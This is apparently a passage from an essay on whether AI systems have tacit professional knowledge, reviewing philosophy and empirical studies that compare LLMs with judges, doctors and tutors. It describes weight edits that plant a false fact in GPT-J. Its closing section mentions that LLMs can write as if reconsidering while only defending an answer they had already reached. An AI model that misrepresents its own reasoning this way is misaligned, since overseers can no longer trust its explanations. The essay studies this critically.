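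Autor called this obstacle "Polanyi's paradox". In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), he gave the examples of cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl and recognising a bird from a glimpse, and he used the paradox to explain why computers had taken over a lot of clerical work but little cleaning or management. He thought engineers could get round it either by simplifying the surroundings until a few rules are enough, as they do in a warehouse, or by letting a machine learn from examples so that nobody has to state the rules.

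The second method, learning from examples, worked so well that researchers grew attached to it. In *Polanyi's Revenge and AI's New Romance with Tacit Knowledge* (2021), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati complained that they used it even for things people could easily have told the machine. Suppose a hospital wants its alarm program to allow for beta blockers, heart drugs that can keep the pulse slow even when a patient is bleeding. A junior doctor needs to be told this only once, but a network trained on patients' records might need hundreds of examples, and the engineers would find it hard to check whether it had learned the right lesson. LLMs make this easier because anyone can type in the fact about beta blockers, but their answers don't always take it into account.

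### Dreyfus on neural networks

Dreyfus accepted that his objection to rule-based systems does not apply to neural networks. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), a new edition of his book, he welcomed them as a sign that a system could respond to a situation without applying a theory of it. The experts he described had learned in much the same way, from thousands of cases.

Dreyfus asked whether a neural network would generalise as people do. A finite set of examples fits many patterns, so the network has to treat new cases as similar to old ones in the ways that matter to us. He illustrated the problem with a story, probably a legend, about an army network trained to spot tanks among trees. It seemed to do well, but then someone noticed that the photographs with tanks had been taken in different weather from those without, and the network had learned to tell sunshine from cloud. In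 a documented case of the same failure, an image classifier relied on a watermark to recognise horses.

Dreyfus thought people agree about similarity because they have similar bodies and lives. A chair and a tree stump have little in common physically, but a person with tired legs sees both as seats. In his view, a network would therefore need a body like ours, with similar needs, pleasures and pains, and would have to grow up in a human culture to judge similarity as we do. Without these, it might learn whatever its trainers rewarded, but its guesses about new cases would sooner or later seem bizarre to us.

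This looks too strong now. Lowney recalls that Dreyfus also said computers could never drive cars, because driving depends on skills that nobody can spell out as instructions. Cars now drive themselves through traffic. Lowney thinks Dreyfus was right about the skill, since engineers trained networks to do much of the work instead of spelling it out, but wrong about what computers would do. LLMs, too, usually treat things as similar when people do. The most likely reason is that the people who wrote their training text have bodies that get tired and hungry, and the text reflects what matters to such people.

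A weaker version of his claim is still defensible. A network that learns from human records which cases are similar may make mistakes in cases the records don't cover, and it has no needs of its own to correct it. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith makes the related point that computers calculate without caring about the world their calculations are about. The night nurse has been frightened herself, which may help her recognise that a silent patient is frightened even if no one has described a case like his.

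### Davies's three conditions

Budding approaches the question by looking inside the network, starting from an account of tacit knowledge that the philosopher Martin Davies published in 1990. On Davies's account, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if some structure inside it corresponds to the rule and helps to cause its behaviour. This requires more than behaving as if it followed the rule, but the rule need not be written down, as it is in an expert system.

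*Semantic description* requires that the system's inputs and outputs stand for something. Budding imagines a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". Its inputs and outputs are words, so it meets this condition easily, as does any LLM.

*Causal systematicity* requires that inputs with a shared meaning produce their outputs through a shared mechanism. "The Eiffel Tower is in …" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to …" depend on the same fact. A network meets the condition if the same part of it produces "Paris" for both. A network that has memorised each sentence separately gives the same answers but doesn't meet the condition. An experimenter can tell the two networks apart by changing the part that produces one of the answers. If the mechanism is shared, this changes the answer to every sentence that depends on the tower's location,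 but if the sentences were memorised separately, it changes only one.

*Syntactic structure* requires that inputs with the shared meaning also have a physical property in common that causes the shared mechanism to process them. In a network, this property could be a pattern of activity that appears whenever the input mentions the Eiffel Tower.

Davies thought networks fail the third condition. A network represents a word as activity spread over many units, and the pattern varies with context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee", so there may be no single property that marks both. Without that property, nothing ensures that both inputs reach the same mechanism, so the network fails the second condition too.

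Budding answers that Davies's requirement was stricter than necessary. An LLM turns each word into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and training gives words with similar meanings similar lists. The two patterns for "coffee" therefore differ but are close together, and she argues that this closeness is enough for the LLM to process them similarly.

Her evidence comes from an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early LLM. They gave it a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and disturbed its internal activity until it no longer produced "Seattle". They then restored the original activity piece by piece to see which piece brought the answer back. This pointed to certain modules in the middle layers, which seemed to work like a lookup. A list of numbers k stands for the subject, and the module's weights W turn it into another list v, which carries facts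 about the subject:

W × k = v

The researchers calculated a small change to W so that the same k for the Eiffel Tower would give a new v that led to "Rome". After this edit, GPT-J placed the tower in Rome when given the original sentence, and usually when given a reworded version. Most of its answers about other things stayed the same. This is roughly what causal systematicity predicts.

Budding acknowledges that the evidence has gaps. Some edits failed to carry over to rewordings, and some changed unrelated answers. When Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work, they found that editing other layers worked about as well as editing the layers the search had identified, so the search may not show where the network stores a fact. Budding also had evidence from only one early model.

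A larger difficulty in applying her conclusion to professional skill is that the two involve different kinds of tacit knowledge, and a network could have either kind without the other. GPT-J could state that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but its knowledge is tacit in Davies's sense because an engineer can't simply read it off the weights. The nurse's knowledge is tacit because she can't fully state it.

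Davies's test is still useful because it distinguishes a general skill from remembered cases. Suppose a hospital has trained a network to predict which patients will deteriorate overnight. Nurses record unusual quietness in many ways, such as "drowsy", "not chatting" or "answers only yes or no". If one part of the network responded to all these phrases, and altering that part changed the predictions for quiet patients but not for patients with infected wounds, the network would have learned something general about quietness. If no such part existed, the network might only be matching new notes to old ones.

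### Polanyi and hidden layers

Lowney compares neural networks with people who have tacit knowledge, partly for the same reason that Davies denies networks have it. Many encounters with the word "coffee" shape a network's representation of it, but no single encounter contains that representation, and concepts such as "hot drink" don't quite fit the patterns the network computes with. Lowney compares this to Polanyi's view that a person attends from many clues to one meaning, and loses the meaning if she turns to examine the clues.

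Lowney also compares how people and neural networks learn. A martial arts student may try for months to follow her instructor's advice about putting her hips into a punch, and then one day she gets the movement right. Lowney likens this to backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. In both cases, no one specifies exactly how each muscle should move or how each weight should change.

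The comparison is suggestive, but some of its criteria are too easy to meet. Goldberg's linear model of a clinician also combined many clues into one judgment, and anyone could read its 11 weights. Lowney's case therefore depends on the tangle in the network's hidden layers, which lie between input and output. But a network with random weights is just as tangled and can't perform any task, so being hard to explain is not evidence of expertise in a machine or a person.

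Lowney (2026), in *Polanyi's Relevance for the Future of Philosophy*, thinks the likeness is limited because people and other animals "dwell in" their bodies. They experience the movement from clues to meaning, whereas existing networks only model it. This difference matters a great deal to whether a network *knows* anything, but less to P2, the premise that practitioners settle hard cases by a skill they cannot fully state, since a surgeon's stitches hold equally well whatever it feels like to make them.

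### What expert communities don't write down

Collins argued in 1990 that expert systems lacked the knowledge embedded in social practice. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) extends the objection to LLMs, using an earlier study in which Collins sent a paper to a small group of physicists who work on detecting gravitational waves. The paper, by a physics professor, attacked the standard way of building detectors. One of the physicists praised its equations and figures and said, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." But they all decided not to pursue it. They hadn't heard of the author or the journal, the journal's authors mostly cited one another, and the argument was of a type that physicists had stopped taking seriously years before.

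Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgments mainly by talking to one another in small, closed groups. LLMs learn from written text, and by the time a community writes something down, it has usually settled the matter. Counting citations wouldn't be an adequate substitute, since it would also rule out every new idea. One of the physicists said he knew he might be missing "an unknown Einstein".

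This is a good account of where physicists get their judgment, but it doesn't show that a machine could never match that judgment. Collins and Thorne allow that an LLM might reach similar verdicts from written sources. They also imagine an LLM that joins a group of physicists and learns from their conversation. They say it would still lack a general training in physics, as Collins did after 45 years among physicists.

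Their experiments use the Monty Hall problem. A contestant chooses one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and the others hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door to reveal a goat and offers her the chance to switch. She should switch, because the car has a 1 in 3 chance of being behind her first choice and a 2 in 3 chance of being behind the remaining door. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, and it still recommended switching, although the contestant could see the car. A year or so later, LLMs got this version right.

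Collins and Thorne suspected that LLMs had improved because people had discussed Fraser's puzzle online, or because developers had corrected the answer by hand. So in late April 2025 they tried a new version, in which the few survivors of an apocalypse play the game. All 20 LLMs they tested advised switching, and those that mentioned the apocalypse mostly added that it made no difference. The researchers also explained the original problem to 14 people and then asked them about the new version. Ten gave usable answers, and all ten considered that a survivor might prefer a goat. If she does, she should stick with her first box, which has a 2 in 3 chance of holding one. One person wanted to switch to the box the host had opened, which was already known to hold a goat.

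Dreyfus would have enjoyed this result. Several people mentioned milk or meat, which come to mind easily for anyone who has to eat.

But the experiment is small, and its design favoured the people. The researchers discarded one "yes" and one "no" because they came without reasons, and the person who said "yes" may have had the same reasons the LLMs gave. The question also doesn't specify which prize the contestant wants, so it is reasonable to assume she wants the car. The LLMs date from early 2025, so their failure is weak evidence about later ones.

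Collins and Thorne expected LLMs to solve the puzzle within a year or two, once people had discussed it, and they would not count that as better reasoning. This makes their theory hard to test. One of their observations also fits it badly. After ChatGPT had learned to solve the version with glass doors, Collins made the doors opaque again but had the goats leave droppings on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled this "perfectly", and they admit they are still puzzled by how it did so. A fairer test would give each new LLM a fresh set of unpublished variations and compare its score with people's.

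Their argument is stronger for what they call overshadowing, in which an LLM misses a change to a text because the original is so common. The writer Nikhil Anand asked GPT-4o about a version of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a box may or may not have died by the time someone looks. In his version the cat was already dead when it went in, but GPT-4o put the chance that it was alive at 50 per cent. A professional could make the same kind of mistake, as the second-year trainees did when they misdiagnosed cases that looked like ones they had just seen, but few people would make it in Anand's example.

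### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

DeepMind gave its chess program AlphaZero the rules and let it play against itself until it was stronger than any person, so it could hardly have learned its skill from human discussion. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues asked whether AlphaZero had learned anything new to people, and whether that knowledge could be taught.

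They looked for concepts in the network's internal activity. For a given position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with a worse line it had considered. They then looked for a list of numbers c, the concept, such that

c · z₁ ≥ c · z₂

where z₁ is the network's activity along the better line and z₂ its activity along the worse one. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results, so c picks out a feature that is stronger in the better lines.

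Many such lists would be useless to a person. The researchers therefore trained a weaker version of the program on positions that illustrated each concept, and kept the concept only if that version then chose better moves in new positions. They also dropped concepts that were already easy to find in human games.

In the final test, four leading grandmasters each solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. However, the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing the solutions, so some of the gain could have come from getting used to puzzles of that kind.

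The researchers didn't put AlphaZero's concepts into words. The grandmasters learned them from examples, as the Dreyfus brothers thought a student nurse learns to recognise laboured breathing. AlphaZero's skill could therefore be taught without being stated, and it hadn't come from a human body or a human community.

### Putting experts' skill into words

An LLM might also help to put into words what human experts can't. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in which children aged about six to eleven made mistakes in maths. An earlier research team had collected each child's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. It had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned what they said into three steps: work out the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify its purpose.

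Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of these conversations and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It listed about eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. The researchers then had GPT-4o reply to 122 new mistakes using different sets of guidance. GPT-4o also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for being useful, caring and human-sounding. Its replies scored 0.25 points higher with the steps drawn from conversations than with the steps drawn from interviews, and 0.72 points higher than with no guidance.

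In a second experiment, 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths read one of the sets of guidance, or none, and wrote their own replies. GPT-4o scored these for usefulness and caring, and the researchers compared them with the experts' replies to the same mistakes.

| Guidance the novices received | Expert's score minus novice's score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without any conversations | 0.48 |
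| GPT-4o's steps from the conversations, limited to three | 0.46 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the conversations, with no limit | −0.09 |

The last group scored about as well as the experts. But most of its advantage over the group with the interview steps was in caring, and the two groups' usefulness scores did not differ significantly. About 60 per cent of the last group's replies opened with something like "Good try". That opening was an instruction in GPT-4o's list, whereas the interview steps included encouragement only as one of many options.

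The title therefore claims too much. The experts had answered another team's questions, and nobody had asked them to write the clearest possible advice for beginners. In a further test of GPT-4o's own replies, those based on general tips from two university web pages did not score significantly lower overall than those based on the conversations, though they scored lower for usefulness. The scores are also uncertain. Eight people with tutoring experience rated 40 of the replies, and their rankings correlated 0.71 with GPT-4o's overall but only 0.54 for usefulness.

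The study shows that an LLM can find a pattern in what experts do and state it so that beginners can use it. That differs from an LLM explaining its own workings, and it doesn't prove that the experts were following those eight steps. Much of what GPT-4o found was probably knowledge that the experts just hadn't mentioned. An expert who praises a child's effort, for example, could easily have told an interviewer so.

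### Which kinds of tacit knowledge networks have

Collins called tacit knowledge "relational" when people could state it but don't, and neural networks plausibly have a good deal of it. Experts who never mention a habit still leave traces of it in their replies, notes and decisions, and training can pick these up. Networks can't learn habits that leave no trace in their training data. For example, an LLM won't learn from published judgments that a certain judge stops reading after ten pages.

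Networks can also have somatic knowledge, which is tacit because of the limits of human bodies and brains. The clearest case is AlphaZero's feel for a chess position. Grandmasters have a similar feel, which is tacit because nobody could hold that many patterns in mind as stated rules. Self-driving cars have some bodily somatic knowledge, while an LLM trained only on text has none. It can describe the loss of resistance an anaesthetist feels when her needle reaches the right place, but it has never had to guide a needle.

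The case that neural networks have collective knowledge is weaker. According to Lowney, Collins once gave the example of recognizing a deliberate misspelling, which depends on knowing what writers do and why. LLMs now usually manage this, so they must have absorbed part of what a society shares. But they learned it mostly from writing, which omits much of what people say only in conversation and may be out of date by the time a network learns from it. Chuma and colleagues agree with Collins and Thorne that communities hold this knowledge. An LLM that only reads what a community has written may be well informed about the community, but it is still largely an outsider.

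P2 can therefore be true of a machine, at least for some tasks. A network trained on enough patients could plausibly acquire the night nurse's sense of how pulse, colour and quietness go together, and neither the network nor its makers could fully state it. The network would have more trouble interpreting this particular man's silence, because the nurse knows he joked with her all yesterday evening and nobody wrote that down.

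## How AI judgments compare with those of professionals

A neural network could have a skill that nobody can put into words and still be worse at the work than the people whose records it learned from. P3 is the claim that skilled judgment is more reliable than the alternatives in cases that rules do not settle, and it needs results to support it for machines as much as for nurses. LLMs do well on medical licensing exams, but those exams mostly test recall. More recently, researchers have given LLMs cases that call for judgment and compared their answers with those of judges and doctors. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or 2025, and developers have since replaced them. Current models could probably repeat the older models' successes, but the older models' failures are only weak evidence that current ones would fail too.

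### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. Participants decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), the case is a real one from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, with two details altered. The four versions differ in whether the defendant comes across as sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision follows precedent or departs from it. Someone who decides strictly by the law should respond to the precedent and ignore any sympathy for the defendant.

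Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy didn't. Law students had behaved similarly in the same experiment, while federal judges had responded to sympathy rather than precedent. Posner and Saran tried several ways of wording the instructions to make GPT-4o decide more like a human judge, but none worked.

The 31 judges were split among four versions, so only about eight saw each one. Precedent could have had a modest effect on them that the experiment was too small to detect.

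### GPT-5 and 61 judges

Posner and Saran's second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, used an ordinary car accident. As Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes it, someone gives a friend a lift, the friend is hurt in a crash, and the court has to decide which state's law governs the claim. American courts make this decision in two main ways. Some follow a rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Others follow a standard and apply the law of the state with the most significant connection to the dispute. The experiment varied whether the court had a rule or a standard, where the accident happened and how sympathetic the parties were.

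GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, reached the legally correct result in every case. The 61 federal judges did so 52 per cent of the time, about as often as random guessing would in a choice between two states' laws.

The comparison exaggerates how consistent machines are, because it sets 61 different judges against one model, GPT-5, answering repeatedly. Different models can disagree as sharply as different people. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked five AI systems, all now older models, whether a company should break a contract when it gets a better offer, if it can fully compensate the other side. Contract law generally requires the compensation but leaves the choice to the company. GPT-5 advised breaking the contract every time, Gemini Pro 71.3 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 per cent of the time. A law firm's choice among these models would therefore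 affect how often it was advised to keep a contract, perhaps without the firm knowing it.

### Did the judges make mistakes or use discretion?

A *Washington Post* column, excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggested two readings of the war crimes experiment. The judges may have been fallible, letting something irrelevant influence them that GPT-4o was right to ignore. Or they may have been wise, recognizing that the legally correct answer would be unjust to this defendant when GPT-4o could not.

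Posner has some sympathy for the second reading. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He thinks LLMs learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which give a judge's formal reasoning but not everything that influenced her decision. Collins and Thorne made a similar complaint about LLMs and physicists.

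The two experiments probably need different explanations. In the car accident case, Posner said, the judges' outcomes were inconsistent and some judges got the facts or the law wrong. A judge who misreads where the crash happened is making a mistake, not exercising discretion. The war crimes case is harder, because the judges' decisions varied with something people do care about. Even so, a judge has discretion only within the law's limits. If precedent settles the appeal, a judge who decides it by sympathy resembles Dworkin's sergeant, who was told to take his most experienced men but took his friends. Her best defence would be Fuller's, that following the clear words of a rule can sometimes defeat its purpose.

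Researchers could learn more about which reading is right by varying how badly the passenger is hurt. Suppose 30 judges see a version in which he is badly hurt and another 30 see one in which he is only bruised, with the law against him in both. If 15 judges in each group decide for him, they have probably misunderstood the law. If 25 do so in the first group and 5 in the second, the judges are responding to his injuries.

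Even if the judges' decisions leaned in one direction, that wouldn't prove the judges wise, since prejudice has the same effect. The researchers could then show each judge the legally correct answer and ask whether she would change her decision. A judge who had made a mistake would presumably correct it, while one who had used discretion would stand by her decision and give a reason. Other judges could then say whether a court may act on that reason.

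The existing results only weakly suggest that judges use the extra discretion a standard gives them. In the accident case, judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and it could also arise because standards are easier to get wrong.

Neither experiment tests P3 directly, because both had a legally correct answer. Salinas et al. (2026) came closer. They had law professors write short answers to 40 contract law questions, chosen to require reasoning and weighing competing arguments. The professors then compared anonymous pairs of answers, one by a colleague and one by either Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro or its tool NotebookLM, which could also consult the casebook. According to Leodex's *Stanford Study*, the 16 professors preferred the LLM's answer in about 75 per cent of nearly 3,000 comparisons.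 They flagged 3.53 per cent of the LLMs' answers as potentially harmful and 12.06 per cent of their colleagues'.

The margin is large and the people judging knew the subject, but they were choosing the better explanation for a student. That doesn't measure skill at making decisions, since a lawyer can set out both sides of a dispute clearly and still be bad at deciding it.

### Script concordance tests

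Medical teachers use the script concordance test for questions on which experienced doctors reasonably disagree. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* explains that each item describes a patient, suggests a hypothesis, such as a diagnosis or a treatment, and then adds one new piece of information. The test taker marks on a scale how this information changes the hypothesis. The score depends on how closely the answer agrees with those of a panel of experts.

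An item could describe the night nurse's patient, a man who had an operation two days ago and has become quiet and pale, but has a normal pulse. The doctor is considering internal bleeding, and then learns that the man takes a beta blocker. The scale for how this changes the likelihood of bleeding runs from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely).

Blood loss usually raises the pulse, but a beta blocker can prevent this, so the normal pulse is no longer much of a reason to doubt that he is bleeding. Bleeding is therefore somewhat more likely than it seemed, though the tablets themselves are not evidence of it. Suppose that 9 of 15 experts answer +1, 3 answer +2 and 3 answer 0. The usual method scores each answer by dividing the number of experts who gave it by the number who gave the most popular answer. So +1 earns a full point, +2 and 0 each earn a third of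 a point, and the negative answers earn nothing.

McCoy and colleagues (2025) collected 750 items from ten sets of test questions, nine of them previously unreleased. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, they compared ten LLMs with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified doctors). OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8 per cent, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9. Lower-scoring models included o1-preview at 58.2, DeepSeek R1 at 55.5 and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.1. All five are now older models. LLMs matched or beat the students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

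*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version of the study with four models, called it surprising that o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained o1-preview to work through a problem at length before answering, and it did better than GPT-4o on other medical tests. The reasoning models chose the ends of the scale too often. They also changed their estimates when new information should have made no difference, which is like deciding that a patient is probably bleeding after learning that he had his tonsils out as a child.

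This is good evidence that those models didn't adjust their opinions as experienced doctors do. It is weaker evidence that their opinions were wrong, because the test measures agreement with experts rather than patient outcomes. Attending physicians also have an advantage because they trained in much the same way as the panel and may share its habits in using the scale. A doctor could mark +1 where a model with the same opinion marks +2.

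A different experiment shows that an AI's answer can be more accurate than doctors' answers when the two disagree. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (*Science*, April 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues used five cases in which 553 practitioners had estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test result. They compared these estimates, and those of the language model o1-preview, with reference probabilities that an expert panel had drawn from published studies. The practitioners' estimates varied much more widely than the model's. For a patient with possible cardiac ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, the model's estimate after the test was much closer to the reference. A test that rewarded agreement with these practitioners could have given the more accurate answer a lower score.

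Experts also disagree among themselves, which limits how often anyone can match their judgments. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* compared LLMs with a panel of breast cancer specialists on contested decisions. The models' first choice matched the panel's 54 to 64 per cent of the time, and the panel's choice was among the models' top two 77 to 89 per cent of the time. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how divided the panel was. If specialists split 60 to 40 on every question, one picked at random would agree with the majority only 60 per cent of the time.

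Epoch AI describes a test that measures how well LLMs rate the quality of arguments and allows for disagreement among human raters. Between four and six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments. The test's makers used the extent of their agreement to estimate that the best achievable correlation with the experts' ratings was around 0.85.

*Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* tested LLMs on prenatal diagnosis, including ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the latter from early 2026. These two models got every matching question right, and the LLMs' overall accuracy equalled or exceeded that of a mid-career doctor. But on questions that described a patient and required a diagnosis from several findings, the best LLM scored up to 25 percentage points lower than the chief physician. A comparison with one senior doctor is weak evidence about senior doctors in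 general, but it suggests that in early 2026 LLMs were still better at recall than at judgment.

### Two medical studies that seem to conflict

In April 2026, two studies seemed to reach opposite conclusions. Brodeur and colleagues reported that an LLM had outperformed doctors, while a study of 21 LLMs reported that the models usually failed at an early stage of diagnosis.

The most realistic of the six experiments by Brodeur and colleagues used the records of 76 patients from an emergency department in Boston. Two attending physicians in internal medicine, OpenAI's o1 and an older model each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them, and when asked to guess they nearly always said they couldn't tell. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a list contained the right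 diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| First assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4 | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6 | 78.9 | 69.7 |

The differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages. Emergency diagnosis meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition fairly well, so it is a task at which physicians can become good. But the comparison included only two physicians, and like o1 they saw only text. The triage record included a note from a nurse, who had already seen the patient and chosen what to record. The result fits the older finding that people are good at collecting information and less good at combining it.

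The study's most quoted figures come from another experiment, which used five cases about how to manage a patient. o1-preview had a median score of 89 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for doctors using conventional resources. A physician who writes as allenlimd objects in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the scoring mostly rewarded long lists. One question, about unexplained weight loss, offered 19 points across 22 items and deducted none for unnecessary tests. The doctors' scores also came from an earlier study with different graders. The objection is persuasive for these figures but weaker for the emergency results, where everyone was limited to five diagnoses.

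*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), published in *JAMA Network Open*, tested 21 models on 29 cases from an online medical manual. Each model worked through the cases in steps, from a differential diagnosis (a list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms) to tests, a final diagnosis and treatment. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, all from 2025. According to Medical Economics, the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time when they had complete information, but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80 per cent of the time.

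Most of the conflict between the two studies comes from how they scored answers. Suppose the manual's answer for the quiet man is internal bleeding, infection and a blood clot in the lung, and he turns out to be bleeding internally. A model lists those three and adds a heart attack. The emergency study would count this as a success because the list includes the right diagnosis. Rao and colleagues would count it as a failure because they required an answer to include every correct option and no incorrect ones.

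Such a standard produces high failure rates even when most individual judgments are correct. If a question has ten options and a model judges each correctly 85 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right with a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20, and so fails about 80 per cent of such questions. The models' average accuracy across all kinds of question was between 81 and 90 per cent.

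The researchers' summary score also looks lower than a simple average would. They plotted each model's accuracy on five kinds of question as a five-sided shape and divided its area by the area for perfect accuracy. Area grows with the square of length, so a model with 90 per cent accuracy on all five would score 0.9², or 0.81. The models scored between about 0.64 and 0.78.

Rao and colleagues also left the models' optional reasoning settings off to test the base models, whereas o1 works through a problem before answering. They didn't test any doctors either, and attending physicians might have come close to the 80 per cent failure rate under the same scoring.

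Rao and colleagues think LLMs settle too early on a single answer where a doctor would keep several possibilities open. They may be right, and this would fit the overconfidence in the script concordance tests. But the failure rate alone doesn't support their explanation, because a model fails whether it lists too many conditions or too few.

A single model can therefore name the right diagnosis more often than two attending physicians and still rarely reproduce a manual's exact list. For the night nurse's patient, it matters more whether a model leaves out something that could kill him. Brodeur and colleagues tested this with 18 teaching cases. In a typical case, o1-preview named 92 per cent of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly better than the doctors' performance.

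Performance also becomes more uneven as tests come closer to hospital work. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, cites a study by Hager and colleagues in which LLMs worked through 2,400 real patients' cases in a simulation. The models made mistakes when following guidelines and interpreting laboratory results, and their answers depended on the order in which they received information, which is a problem on a ward because doctors can't arrange for test results to arrive in a helpful order.

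### Choosing between principles

A diagnosis can usually be shown to be right or wrong, but there may be no later result to check when a professional has to choose between two things that both matter, such as being frank with a patient and keeping him calm. Buyl and colleagues dealt with this by measuring how people and LLMs choose when stated principles disagree. The choices, each between two possible answers to a user's question, came from two datasets that developers use to train LLMs to avoid harm.

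For each pair of answers, a principle can favour the first, favour the second or favour neither. Buyl and colleagues define four terms from this:

- **Consensus** means that at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other.
- **Conflict** means that at least two principles favour different answers.
- **Indifference** means that no principle favours either answer.
- **Arbitrariness** is the share of consensus cases in which someone chooses the answer that the principles oppose, leaving out cases where they express no preference.

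Suppose someone asks about a headache. "Take an aspirin" may be the more helpful answer, but "See a doctor" better follows the principle of referring people to experts. The person choosing between them has to use discretion, as a judge does when Dworkin's principles conflict. When the principles agree, they settle the choice.

Buyl and colleagues used 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and found conflict in about 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. They used these conflicts to rank the principles that people and models tended to favour. They then calculated discrepancy, the percentage of pairs of principles that a model ranked in the opposite order from people. It is 0 per cent for identical rankings and 100 per cent for reversed ones. With 21 principles there are 210 pairs, so a discrepancy of 35 per cent means that the model and people order about 74 pairs differently.

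The table gives percentages for the two collections, HH from Anthropic and PKU from Peking University. All the models are older ones.

| Who chose | Arbitrariness (HH) | Arbitrariness (PKU) | Discrepancy (HH) | Discrepancy (PKU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9 | 14.4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.93 | 35.1 | 25.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 | 6.9 | 36.6 | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6 | 7.7 | 52.8 | 16.1 |
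| Llama-3 8B, after training on people's choices | 67.3 | 50.3 | 71.2 | 51.9 |

The people who labelled the HH collection gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and little to being helpful or protecting free speech, as expected in a collection about avoiding harm. No principle took priority every time, so the labellers were weighing principles rather than applying a fixed order. GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek mostly ranked democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views near the top.

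Training on people's choices didn't reliably pass on their priorities. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, then use its scores to train an LLM. A reward model built on Llama-3 8B had a discrepancy of only 14.3 per cent on HH. But an LLM trained with such reward models had a discrepancy of 71.2 per cent, slightly worse than the 69.0 per cent it had before that training.

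Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which answer each principle favoured, then tested GPT-4o against those decisions. Its very low arbitrariness scores therefore mainly show that it agreed with itself, not that it has good judgment. The researchers acknowledge this problem, which also affects the other scores. If a person's choice counts as arbitrary, she disagreed with GPT-4o's reading of the principles, but her reading may have been better.

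The people who chose between the answers had probably never seen the 21 principles. The researchers took these from a different project because neither collection of choices came with a full list of the principles behind it. Someone who chose against all 21 might have been careless, or might have had a good reason that wasn't on the list. A choice between two answers doesn't show which, and the same uncertainty applies to the federal judges. These people also weren't selected for professional expertise. Anthropic, for example, largely let crowdworkers follow their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. To compare LLMs with professionals, researchers would need doctors or lawyers to make the choices and explain them. They would also need several people, rather than one of the models being tested, to judge what each principle required.

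## Whether AI systems can reflect on and explain their judgments

According to Schön, good professionals notice when a case doesn't fit, reframe it and learn from the result. Under his reflective contract, they also give clients the reasons for their advice. An LLM can write as if it were doing any of these things. For example, it can write "Wait, let me reconsider" and then defend the answer it had already reached. Researchers have tested whether a model's behavior changes when it writes such text, and whether its account of its reasons matches what happens inside it.

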